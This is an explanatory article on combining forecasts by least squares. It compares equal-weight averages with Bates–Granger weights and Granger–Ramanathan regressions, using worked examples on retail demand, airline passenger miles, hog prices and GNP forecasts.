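# Combining forecasts by least squares: when a simple linear average is hard to beat

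## What it means to combine forecasts, and the two simple baselines

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The forecasts may come from statistical models, physical simulations or experts, and the quantity may be next quarter's inflation, tomorrow's electricity price or the flow of a river. The person combining them takes the individual forecasts as given and uses only their values and past record. The practice has spread steadily. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that the share of published forecasting papers dealing with combination had reached 13.8% in 2021. The classical problem is to combine point forecasts, which are single numbers. Combining whole probability distributions raises further difficulties, because the combined distribution must also express the right amount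 of uncertainty.

Suppose a retailer has two forecasts of next month's demand for a product, A from the sales staff and B from a statistical model. The retailer has also recorded both forecasts and the actual sales for each of the past four months.

| Month | Demand | Forecast A | Forecast B | Error of A | Error of B | Average of A and B | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 118 | 120 | +4 | +2 | 119 | +3 |
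| 2 | 100 | 102 | 100 | −2 | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| 3 | 96 | 94 | 100 | +2 | −4 | 97 | −1 |
| 4 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 0 | −2 | 79 | −1 |

Demand is the *outcome*. A and B are the *component forecasts*, and their number, m, is 2. An *error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The four rows form the *training record*, whose length, T, is 4.

Three figures summarize the errors of each component forecast. The *bias* is the average error. It is +1 for A, which tends to run low, and −1 for B, which tends to run high. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from the bias, which is 5 for both. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared error, which is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6 for A and also 6 for B. As Nau points out in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, the MSE equals the variance plus the square of the bias, which in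 this case is 5 + 1 = 6.

The *covariance* is the average product of A's and B's errors, each measured from its own bias, and here it is 1. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the *correlation*, which can range from −1 to +1 and here is 1/5 = 0.2. A and B therefore have a slight tendency to miss in the same direction.

### Why a combination can beat its best member

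The average, shown in the last column of the table, has an MSE of 3, half that of either forecast. Part of the gain comes from offsetting biases, since one forecast runs low by 1 and the other high by 1. The rest comes from noise that cancels. In month 3, for instance, A was 2 too low and B was 4 too high, so the average was 1 too high.

How much noise cancels depends on the correlation between the forecast errors. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Clements (2017) derives this result in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. With σ² = 5, the average has an error variance of 3 when ρ = 0.2. The gain is very small when ρ = 0.9, where the variance is 4.75, and there is no gain when ρ = 1. Ideally, the forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but Wang and colleagues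 note that this rarely happens because forecasters mostly use overlapping information and similar methods.

The older practice was to pick the better forecast and discard the other. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, thought this unwise when the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. They wrote that this information can come from variables the other forecaster ignored, or from different assumptions about how the same variables are related. They added that a difference in assumptions does not guarantee that the combination will improve on the better forecast.

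The first case is forecasts based on different variables. Clements sets out Granger's 1989 argument about forecasters who share some information but also each have some of their own. For example, the shared information might point to a demand of 100, while one forecaster's private information adds 4 and the other's adds 6. Someone with all the information would forecast 110, but the two forecasters report 104 and 106, which average 105. Averaging the forecasts halves each private signal, so it is worse than pooling the information behind them. However, anyone who also had the shared-information forecast of 100 could recover 110 by adding the two reports and subtracting 100. That is still a linear combination, but with weights of 1, 1 and −1 instead of the equal weights of a simple average.

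Clements reworks a real example from Bates and Granger in which two forecasts rest on different assumptions. Both forecast an index of output in the British gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965, using only the index's own past. One model fits a straight line and the other fits exponential growth, and each year's forecast comes from models estimated on data up to the year before. Over the sixteen years, the squared errors add up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential curve. A combination with a weight of 0.16 on the line and 0.84 on the curve lowers the sum to 78.8, even though most people would drop the straight line based on its record alone.

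Nobody could have used the weight of 0.16 at the time, because it comes from the full sixteen years of errors. Much of the gain also comes from correcting bias, since the line ran low by 2.1 on average and the curve ran high by 1.1. Correcting the curve each year by its average past error, without combining the forecasts, brings the sum to 77.0. Equal weights would have given a sum of about 110 on the same published errors, clearly worse than the exponential curve alone.

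An equal-weight average can have a larger MSE than its best member, but its MSE cannot exceed the average of its members' MSEs. This bound matters because nobody knows beforehand which member will turn out best. The fair comparison is therefore with the model a forecaster would have picked in advance, and *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) reports that combinations have frequently outperformed that model on average. *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018) accordingly treats combining primarily as a hedge against choosing the wrong model, and any improvement over the best component as a bonus.

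### The general linear combination

All the combinations so far have the same form. Write f₁ₜ to fₘₜ for the component forecasts of period t. The combined forecast is an intercept plus a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_0 + w_1 f_{1t} + w_2 f_{2t} + \dots + w_m f_{mt}$$

The *equal-weight average* sets the intercept w₀ to zero and every weight to 1/m. It needs no training record, because it estimates nothing.

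The *least-squares combination* chooses the intercept and the weights that make the sum of squared errors over the training record as small as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t - w_0 - w_1 f_{1t} - \dots - w_m f_{mt}\right)^2$$

This is an ordinary multiple regression of the outcome on the component forecasts. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one. The intercept corrects for bias, and Weiss and colleagues count it as an advantage of the method that the combined forecast is unbiased even when a component forecast is biased.

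For the retailer's four months, least squares gives an intercept of −10, a weight of 0.5 on A and a weight of 0.6 on B. The fitted values are 121, 101, 97 and 77. Each differs from demand by 1, so the MSE is 1, compared with 3 for the equal-weight average. If the forecasts for month 5 are 110 from A and 114 from B, the equal-weight average is 112 and the least-squares combination is −10 + 55 + 68.4 = 113.4.

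The comparison of 1 with 3 is biased in favor of the regression. Least squares can choose equal weights and a zero intercept, so the fitted combination can never do worse than the equal-weight average on the training record. An MSE computed on the data used to fit the weights is *in-sample*. The retailer cares about *out-of-sample* accuracy, which is measured on months not used in the fitting. If demand in month 5 turns out to be 111, the equal-weight average will have missed by 1 and the least-squares combination by 2.4.

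One new month is weak evidence, and waiting for more takes time. The retailer can use *leave-one-out cross-validation* to estimate the out-of-sample error from its existing record. It removes one month, fits the weights on the others, forecasts the missing month and records the error, then repeats this for every month.

| Month left out | Intercept | Weight on A | Weight on B | Forecast | Demand | Error |
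|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 118 | 122 | +4 |
| 2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 104 | 100 | −4 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| 4 | −21 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 74 | 78 | +4 |

The regression's leave-one-out MSE is 16. The equal-weight average still has an MSE of 3 because it has no weights to refit. Depending on which month is left out, the regression gives forecast A all the weight or none of it. Fitting three coefficients to four observations is an extreme example, and with four hundred months the in-sample and leave-one-out MSEs would be nearly the same. Leave-one-out also has a weakness with data that arrive in time order, because it forecasts month 1 from months 2 to 4. A stricter check fits the weights for each month using only earlier months.

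### From the 1960s to the present

The mathematician Laplace was working out how to combine two estimators in 1818, but the literature on combining forecasts began in the 1960s. Clements recounts that G. A. Barnard showed in 1963 that the plain average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles had a smaller error variance than either forecast. Crane and Crotty (1967), in *A Two-Stage Forecasting Model*, fed forecasts from exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values that favours recent ones) into a multiple regression to predict bank deposits, and updated the coefficients using only data available at the time. Two years later Bates and Granger gave the general argument for combining forecasts and derived weights from past errors. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that the best of three linear schemes added a constant and let the weights sum to any value, and they tested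 it on forecasts of quarterly hog prices. Their regression was not entirely new, as Clemen (1989) noted in *Combining forecasts*, citing Crane and Crotty, but it led to a series of more elaborate econometric studies. Clemen annotated more than 200 items in his review and concluded that combining improves accuracy and that simple methods often perform well against complex ones. Wang and colleagues later extended the review to time-varying weights, nonlinear combinations and machine learning, and still found simple schemes hard to beat.

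### Which method is the simple one?

In most of this literature, and always in economics, "simple" refers to the equal-weight average, sometimes with close relatives such as the median. Its reputation rests partly on forecasting competitions. Clemen reports that in the M-competition of 1982, which ran many methods on 1,001 series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods and the other combination tried. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, decades later. Fitted weights, including those from least squares, are often among the losers in these comparisons. This outcome is common enough to have a name, the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, find it odd because fitting the weights is itself only "a simple least squares regression".

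In hydrology, the simple method that is hard to beat is least squares regression. Hydrologists who combine river-flow models often have thousands of daily observations and fewer than ten models. On records of that length, plain least squares has matched sophisticated Bayesian schemes that need far more computation, while the equal-weight average has done much worse. A hydrologist and an economist can therefore both report that a simple linear combination was hard to beat and still disagree completely about whether to estimate the weights.

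## Weights that sum to one

The fitted weights that economists compare with the equal-weight average are usually based on a formula that Bates and Granger derived for two forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts*. The formula gives the least-squares combination with no intercept and with weights that must sum to one.

### Why the weights add up to one

Without an intercept, the error of a combined forecast splits into two parts:

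$$y_t - \sum_i w_i f_{it} = \Big(1 - \sum_i w_i\Big)\,y_t + \sum_i w_i e_{it}$$

Here eᵢₜ is the error of component forecast i in period t. If every component forecast is unbiased, the second part averages zero. The first part averages zero only if the weights sum to one or the outcome averages zero. If a retailer's demand averages 100 and the weights sum to 0.9, the combined forecast is too low by 10 on average, even though neither component forecast is biased. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, use the same split to show that variation in the outcome becomes part of the combined forecast's error when the weights don't sum to one.

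When the weights sum to one, the combined error is the weighted average of the component errors, with no separate term for the outcome. Past errors are then enough to fit the weights. Individual weights can still be negative or larger than one. In Granger's example, the weights that recovered the pooled information were 1, 1 and −1, which also sum to one.

### The optimal weight for two forecasts

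Give forecast 1 the weight w and forecast 2 the weight 1 − w. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for their error variances and σ₁₂ for the covariance. If both are unbiased, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\sigma_{12}$$

This is a U-shaped curve in w. Its slope is 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)σ₁₂, and setting the slope to zero gives the optimal weight on forecast 1:

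$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. SMU's lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that the solution is a minimum because this variance cannot be negative. At w*, the expected squared error is (σ₁²σ₂² − σ₁₂²) divided by the same denominator, and it never exceeds the smaller of the two error variances.

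Suppose forecast 1 has an error variance of 4 and forecast 2 has an error variance of 9. The best weight for forecast 2 depends heavily on the covariance of their errors. The table also shows equal weights and *inverse-MSE weights*, which are inversely proportional to each forecast's MSE and here are 0.69 and 0.31.

| Covariance | Optimal weight on forecast 1 | Optimal weight on forecast 2 | MSE, optimal weights | MSE, inverse-MSE weights | MSE, equal weights |
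|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.56 | 3.62 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 3.67 | 4.90 | 5.75 |

When the covariance equals the smaller variance, the less accurate forecast gets zero weight. When the covariance is larger, that forecast gets a negative weight because it exaggerates the mistake the two forecasts share. With a covariance of 5, for example, when forecast 1 misses by 4, forecast 2 misses by 5 in the same direction on average. Moving away from forecast 2 corrects part of the shared mistake and reduces the average miss from 4 to about 3.7.

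The British utilities index is a real example. After correcting both trend forecasts for their average past errors, Clements reports an optimal weight of −0.22 on the straight line. This weight lowers the sum of squared errors to 72.6, from 77.0 for the corrected exponential curve alone. Like the earlier weight of 0.16, it could only be found in hindsight.

### The general formula and its special cases

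Newbold and Granger extended the method to more than two forecasts in 1974. Put the error variances on the diagonal of an m × m matrix Σ and the covariances elsewhere, and write **1** for a column of m ones. The optimal weights are

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

The numerator is the sum of each row of the inverse matrix. The denominator is the total of those row sums, so the weights sum to one. With variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 2, the rows of the inverse sum to 7/32 and 2/32. Dividing by their total, 9/32, gives weights of 7/9 and 2/9. The resulting MSE is one over the total, or 32/9 ≈ 3.56, as in the table.

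At these weights, the combined error has the same covariance with every component error. If its covariance with one of them were lower, shifting a little weight to that forecast would reduce the MSE, so the weights would not be optimal.

**Inverse-MSE weights** are optimal when the errors are uncorrelated. The matrix is then diagonal, and forecast i receives

$$w_i = \frac{1/\mathrm{MSE}_i}{\sum_j 1/\mathrm{MSE}_j}$$

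Forecast errors are usually correlated. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined 1,229 pairs of forecasters who predicted US output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that most of the correlations were strongly positive and only one was negative. Inverse-MSE weights ignore these correlations, but they can still be useful in practice because an estimated covariance may be so poor that using it does more harm than ignoring it. Bates and Granger proposed five ways of fitting weights from past errors, and three of them ignore the correlation. According to Wang and colleagues, two larger studies, by Newbold and Granger in 1974 and by Winkler and Makridakis in 1983, found that combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that used them.

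For the utilities index, before any bias correction, inverse-MSE weights would put 0.24 on the straight line, compared with the best weight of 0.16. The sum of squared errors would be about 81, still below the exponential curve's 84.4. Stock and Watson later proposed a family of schemes that weight each forecast in proportion to one over its MSE, raised to a power k. Setting k to 1 gives inverse-MSE weights, and setting it to 0 gives the equal-weight average.

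Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum. For two forecasts, this only requires equal variances, whatever the covariance. The retailer's two forecasts meet this condition, so the sum-to-one fit returns their equal-weight average.

With three or more forecasts, equal weights can be optimal even if some forecasts are more accurate than others. For example, three forecasts might have error variances of 5, 4 and 4, with a covariance of 1 between the first and each of the others, and 2 between the second and third. Each row of the covariance matrix sums to 7, so the optimal weights are all one third. The first forecast is the least accurate, but its errors are less correlated with the others. Inverse-MSE weights would give it only 0.29.

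### The same weights from a regression

A forecaster can get the sum-to-one weights from ordinary least squares without building a covariance matrix. Start with the combination of two forecasts plus an error:

$$y_t = w f_{1t} + (1-w) f_{2t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Subtracting forecast 2 from both sides leaves

$$y_t - f_{2t} = w\,(f_{1t} - f_{2t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

This is a regression of the outcome minus forecast 2 on forecast 1 minus forecast 2, with no intercept. The left side is the error of forecast 2, and the regressor equals the error of forecast 2 minus that of forecast 1. The least-squares slope is therefore

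$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum e_{2t}^2 - \sum e_{1t}e_{2t}}{\sum e_{1t}^2 + \sum e_{2t}^2 - 2\sum e_{1t}e_{2t}}$$

which is the optimal-weight formula with sums of past errors in place of the unknown variances and covariance. For m forecasts, the forecaster subtracts one of them from the outcome and from all the others, then fits m − 1 slopes. The forecast used as the base gets whatever weight is left. Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that this restricted regression and the Bates–Granger formula always give identical weights.

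In this regression, the information about the weights comes from months in which the two forecasts differ. A month in which they agree has a regressor of zero and gives no evidence for favoring either one, while a month in which they differ greatly can dominate the fit.

### Airline passenger miles in 1953

Bates and Granger illustrated their argument with two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles, which Barnard had averaged in 1963. One set came from exponential smoothing and the other from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past shocks. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve pairs of errors. The first two columns of figures below show these errors, and the other columns are calculated from them.

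| Month | Error, exponential smoothing | Error, Box–Jenkins | Smoothing forecast minus Box–Jenkins forecast | Leverage | Weight on smoothing, month left out | Error with that weight | Error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0.01 | 0.47 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −16 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
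| April | 18 | 22 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −12 | 0.07 | 0.45 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −5 | 0.01 | 0.43 | −19.9 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | 34 | 0.57 | 0.72 | −14.5 | −7.0 |
| August | −16 | 2 | 18 | 0.16 | 0.54 | −7.8 | −7.0 |
| September | −12 | −11 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −1 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
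| December | −13 | −7 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The squared errors add up to 2,353 for exponential smoothing and 2,252 for Box–Jenkins, which gives MSEs of 196 and 188. The products of the paired errors add up to 1,297. The fitted weight on exponential smoothing is therefore

$$\hat{w} = \frac{2252 - 1297}{2353 + 2252 - 2 \times 1297} = \frac{955}{2011} = 0.475$$

and Box–Jenkins gets 0.525. The fitted combination has an in-sample MSE of 149.9, compared with 150.0 for the equal-weight average. Nearly all the gain over the individual forecasts comes from combining them, and almost none comes from choosing the weight. The curve is also flat near its minimum. Moving the weight by 0.1 from its best value would raise the MSE by only 1.7.

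Both forecasts were too high on average in 1953, exponential smoothing by 4.75 and Box–Jenkins by 2.17, so the assumption of no bias does not fit the record exactly. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, show that adding an intercept to the sum-to-one regression is the same as correcting each forecast for its average error and then combining them. For the airline data, this would change the weight on exponential smoothing to 0.53.

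The fitted weight and the equal-weight average differ much more clearly under leave-one-out cross-validation. The MSE of the fitted weight rises to 169, while that of the equal-weight average stays at 150. The total squared error of the refitted combinations exceeds that of equal weights by 228, and July accounts for 160 of this.

In July, exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box–Jenkins was 10 too low, so their simple average was 7 too high. Fitting the weights to the other months alone raises the weight on exponential smoothing to 0.72. Because exponential smoothing was the worse forecast in July, the combined forecast for that month is then 14.5 too high, about twice the error of the simple average.

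*The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) defines *leverage* as the influence of an observed value on its own fitted value. In a regression with one slope and no intercept, a month's leverage is its squared regressor divided by the sum of all the squared regressors. For July, this is 34²/2,011 = 0.575. If July's passenger miles had been 10 higher with the same two forecasts, the fitted combined forecast for July would have risen by 5.75.

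Leverages range from 0 to 1 and add up to the number of fitted coefficients. With one weight and twelve months, the average leverage is 0.083. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any observation whose leverage is more than twice the average. July's is almost seven times the average, while November, when both forecasts missed by exactly 12, has zero leverage.

High leverage also makes the in-sample error look better than it should. Carnegie Mellon's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explains that the least-squares fit is pulled toward such points, so their errors tend to be small. With all twelve months in the fit, the July error is −6.1. Stanford's *Leave one out cross-validation (LOOCV)* shows that dividing the in-sample error by one minus the leverage gives the leave-one-out error without refitting. For July, −6.1/0.425 gives the same −14.5.

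July is still worth keeping, because a month when the forecasts disagree sharply is the best evidence about which one to trust. Hoaglin and Welsch also warn that dropping a high-leverage point can make the estimate much less precise. But 1953 has only one such month. Inverse-MSE weights depend less on July because they ignore the covariance. Their weight on exponential smoothing stays between 0.45 and 0.55 whichever month is left out, and their leave-one-out MSE is about 155.

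Twelve months are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but not to show how fitted and equal weights compare in general. They also contain less information than twelve independent months would, because the errors persist. Liu and Vasnev put the correlation between one month's equal-weight error and the next at around 54%. A different year could have favored the fitted weight. The accuracy a forecaster should expect to lose by estimating weights depends on the length of the record and the number of forecasts, and one airline series is not enough to determine it.

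## Adding an intercept and freeing the weights

Weights that sum to one keep a combination unbiased only if the component forecasts are unbiased to begin with. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, recommended dropping the restriction and adding an intercept. They compared three least-squares regressions of the outcome on the component forecasts, shown here with eₜ for the error of the combined forecast in period t:

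| Regression | Coefficients to fit | Conditions at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one, no intercept | m − 1 | Σ fᵢₜeₜ is the same for every forecast i |
| Free weights, no intercept | m | Σ fᵢₜeₜ = 0 for every forecast i |
| Free weights and an intercept | m + 1 | Σ fᵢₜeₜ = 0 for every forecast i, and Σ eₜ = 0 |

The conditions in the last column are the *normal equations*, and solving them gives the coefficients. They come from setting the slope of the sum of squared errors to zero. Raising the weight wᵢ changes that sum at a rate of −2Σ fᵢₜeₜ, so with free weights Σ fᵢₜeₜ must be zero for each forecast. Under the sum-to-one restriction, raising one weight means lowering another, so these totals only have to be equal. The intercept adds the condition that the errors sum to zero, so the combined forecast has no bias on the training record.

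In matrix form, with the forecasts in a table F of T rows and m columns and the outcomes in a column **y**, the equations for free weights are

$$F'F\,\mathbf{w} = F'\mathbf{y}$$

For the regression with an intercept, F gains a column of ones and **w** gains the entry w₀.

### The best fit on the training record

The regression with free weights and an intercept always has the smallest squared error in-sample. Any weights that sum to one are also available to the regression with free weights, and any free weights are available to the regression with an intercept, which can set the intercept to zero. The minimum over a larger set of candidates cannot be higher than the minimum over a smaller set inside it. Writing SSE for the sum of squared errors on the training record, this gives

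$$\text{SSE}_{\text{free, intercept}} \le \text{SSE}_{\text{free}} \le \text{SSE}_{\text{sum to one}} \le \text{SSE}_{\text{equal}}$$

The equal-weight average comes last because its weights also sum to one. Zou and colleagues give the size of the gaps. If the free weights without an intercept sum to s, then

$$\text{SSE}_{\text{sum to one}} - \text{SSE}_{\text{free}} = \frac{(s-1)^2}{\mathbf{1}'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

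The gap between free weights with and without an intercept is likewise proportional to the square of the fitted intercept.

Extra coefficients can lower the in-sample error even if they capture nothing real. A column of random digits, added as another "forecast", would almost always do so. Zou and colleagues split the expected squared error on new data into three parts: noise in the outcome that no combination can remove, the squared bias of the combined forecast, and the variance from fitting the weights on a finite record. Freeing the coefficients tends to reduce the bias and increase the variance. Their analysis also assumes that the outcome will keep the same linear relation to the forecasts as in the past. If that relation shifts, the regression with the best past fit can be badly wrong.

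### What the intercept and the weight sum do

Suppose demand for a product averages 100, four situations occur equally often, and the record is long enough to make estimation error negligible. One forecast is 6 too low on average. The other is unbiased but overreacts, averaging 120 when demand averages 110 and 80 when demand averages 90.

| Situation | Demand | Low forecast | Wide forecast | Average of the two |
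|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 106 | 116 | 111 |
| 2 | 109 | 102 | 124 | 113 |
| 3 | 89 | 86 | 76 | 81 |
| 4 | 91 | 82 | 84 | 83 |

To fit the regression with an intercept, first measure everything from its own average. The variances of the two forecasts are 104 and 416, their covariance is 192, and their covariances with demand are 100 and 200. The normal equations for the weights are then

$$104w_1 + 192w_2 = 100, \qquad 192w_1 + 416w_2 = 200$$

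The solution is a weight of 0.5 on the low forecast and 0.25 on the wide one. The intercept makes up the difference in the averages, which is 100 − 0.5 × 94 − 0.25 × 100 = 28. The next table compares this fit with the other combinations, including two intermediate forms.

| Combination | Intercept | Weight on low forecast | Weight on wide forecast | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 36.0 |
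| Weights sum to one | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 27.6 |
| Equal weights after bias correction | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27.0 |
| Free weights, no intercept | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 5.5 |
| Intercept and one slope on the average | 35.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Free weights and an intercept | 28.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The full regression's weights sum to 0.75, which damps the swings. Of its intercept of 28, 25 is the missing quarter of average demand, and the other 3 corrects the bias of the low forecast (6 times its weight of 0.5). In general, if ȳ is the average outcome, bᵢ the bias of forecast i and s the sum of the weights, the intercept is

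$$w_0 = (1-s)\,\bar{y} + \sum_i w_i b_i$$

Without an intercept, the fit can raise the level only by making the weights sum to more than one, which is the opposite of damping. The fitted weights therefore sum to 1.06, with almost no weight on the wide forecast.

SMU's lecture notes reserve the regression with an intercept for cases where at least one forecast is biased. That is too narrow, because an unbiased forecast can still need correcting, as the wide one does. The weights can also properly sum to more than one, such as when the forecasts vary too little or when each contains information the others lack.

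Damping pulls the combined forecast towards the past average, which is a risk if the level of the series changes. Suppose demand settles at 150, with the low forecast at 144 and the wide one at 150. The equal-weight average is 147, but the full regression gives 28 + 72 + 37.5 = 137.5.

Bordley (1986), in *Linear combination of forecasts with an intercept*, derived the intercept form from Bayesian principles, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it given evidence. The formula is a weighted average of the experts' forecasts and the decision-maker's own prior forecast. In the example, the prior forecast has the missing weight of 0.25 and a value of 28/0.25 = 112. It is above 100 because it also offsets the low forecast's bias.

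The two intermediate forms fit fewer coefficients. Correcting each forecast by its average past error and then taking equal weights is the same as correcting the equal-weight average by its own average error, so it takes one coefficient. Regressing the outcome on the equal-weight average takes two, an intercept and a slope:

$$\hat{y}_t = a + b\,\bar{f}_t$$

Here f̄ₜ is the equal-weight average of the forecasts for period t. A slope of 1 leaves only the bias correction, and a slope below 1 damps the average. With ten component forecasts, this regression still has only two coefficients, while the full regression has eleven. The two-coefficient regression weights all the forecasts equally, even when some are more accurate than others, but in the example it lowers the MSE to 1.4 because most of the error comes from the level and swings of the average.

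### The hog-price test

Granger and Ramanathan's evidence for the full regression came from quarterly hog prices. *Exercise 11 Key* (Fomby, 2016), a set of worked answers for a forecasting course, compares the full regression with sum-to-one weights on hog prices that Brandt and Bessler published in 1983. One component forecast comes from an econometric model and the other from a Box–Jenkins (ARIMA) model. The sixteen quarters from 1976 to 1979 are the training data, and the eight quarters of 1980 and 1981 are the test data.

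Fomby gives the test errors for the equal-weight average, the sum-to-one weights and the full regression. The other figures in the table are calculated from the same prices and forecasts.

| Combination | Intercept | Weight on econometric model | Weight on ARIMA | In-sample MSE | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Equal weights after bias correction | −1.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
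| Intercept and one slope on the average | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 10.2 | 30.9 |
| Weights sum to one | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 10.7 | 29.8 |
| Free weights, no intercept | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 10.0 | 30.7 |
| Free weights and an intercept | 2.89 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The full regression does best in the test, as Granger and Ramanathan would have expected, but it beats the sum-to-one weights by only 2%. The in-sample ranking does not hold in the test, where freeing the weights without adding an intercept increased the error. The ARIMA forecast alone had a test MSE of 30.6, lower than the equal-weight average's.

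Fomby concludes that one or both forecasts must be biased, which is why the intercept and free weights help. The data only weakly support this. The equal-weight average was too high by 1.26 in the training period but by only 0.07 in the test period, and subtracting the training bias raised its test MSE from 31.0 to 32.4. The sum-to-one fit, which has no intercept and simply puts more weight on ARIMA, achieved about two thirds of the full regression's gain over equal weights.

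Eight quarters is also a very small test. In the third quarter of 1980, the price jumped from 31 to 46 and both forecasts were far too low. That quarter accounts for more than half of the full regression's squared error in the test. In the last quarter of 1981, the econometric forecast was almost 8 too high, which hurt the equal-weight average most. Without the 1981 quarter, the equal-weight average would have had an MSE of 32.0 and the full regression 32.4.

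### Clemen's reply and the GNP forecasts

Clemen (1986) answered in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* that restrictions may be worth imposing when the purpose is prediction. A slightly wrong restriction adds some bias, but it also leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate. If it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias, the restricted combination forecasts better. Clemen found small gains of this kind when combining forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from four econometric models.

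Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, give a detailed comparison for forecasts from four such models: Wharton, Chase, DRI and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They combined forecasts of growth in nominal and real GNP, one to four quarters ahead, with about 45 observations for each series. They refitted the weights every quarter on the preceding 20 observations and measured errors only on forecasts outside the fit. These are the MSEs:

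| Series and quarters ahead | Equal-weight average | Weights sum to one | Free weights, no intercept | Free weights and an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 30.7 |
| Nominal, 2 | 31.9 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Nominal, 3 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Nominal, 4 | 47.9 | 76.5 | 55.5 | 45.0 |
| Real, 1 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 18.7 |
| Real, 2 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 |
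| Real, 3 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| Real, 4 | 22.3 | 31.0 | 27.9 | 28.6 |

Granger and Ramanathan wrote that the usual weighted average should be "abandoned in favour of an unrestricted linear combination including a constant term". Clemen and Winkler quote this and say their evidence runs counter to it. Adding the intercept to free weights raised the MSE in seven of the eight series. The full regression beat the equal-weight average in only two of the eight.

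The case for the sum-to-one restriction is less clear. Weights restricted this way beat the full regression in five series and lost in three, once by a wide margin. The equal-weight average beat the restricted weights in seven, so for these data the case for not fitting weights at all is stronger. The full regression had little information for estimating its five coefficients, because there were only 20 observations and the correlations between forecast errors ran from 0.82 to 0.96.

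Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, found that their restricted combination beat both the unrestricted one and the equal-weight average, but was no better than the best individual forecast.

*Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations* (1992) shows analytically that the gain from a restriction depends on the number of observations and on the mean level of the training data. The hog prices suggest why the level matters. They averaged 44, so without an intercept a change of 0.01 in the sum of the weights moves the combined forecast by about 0.44. The data therefore determine the sum precisely, at 0.98, and fixing it at one removes little uncertainty. An intercept can account for the level, so the fitted sum can move further from one, and it falls to 0.92.

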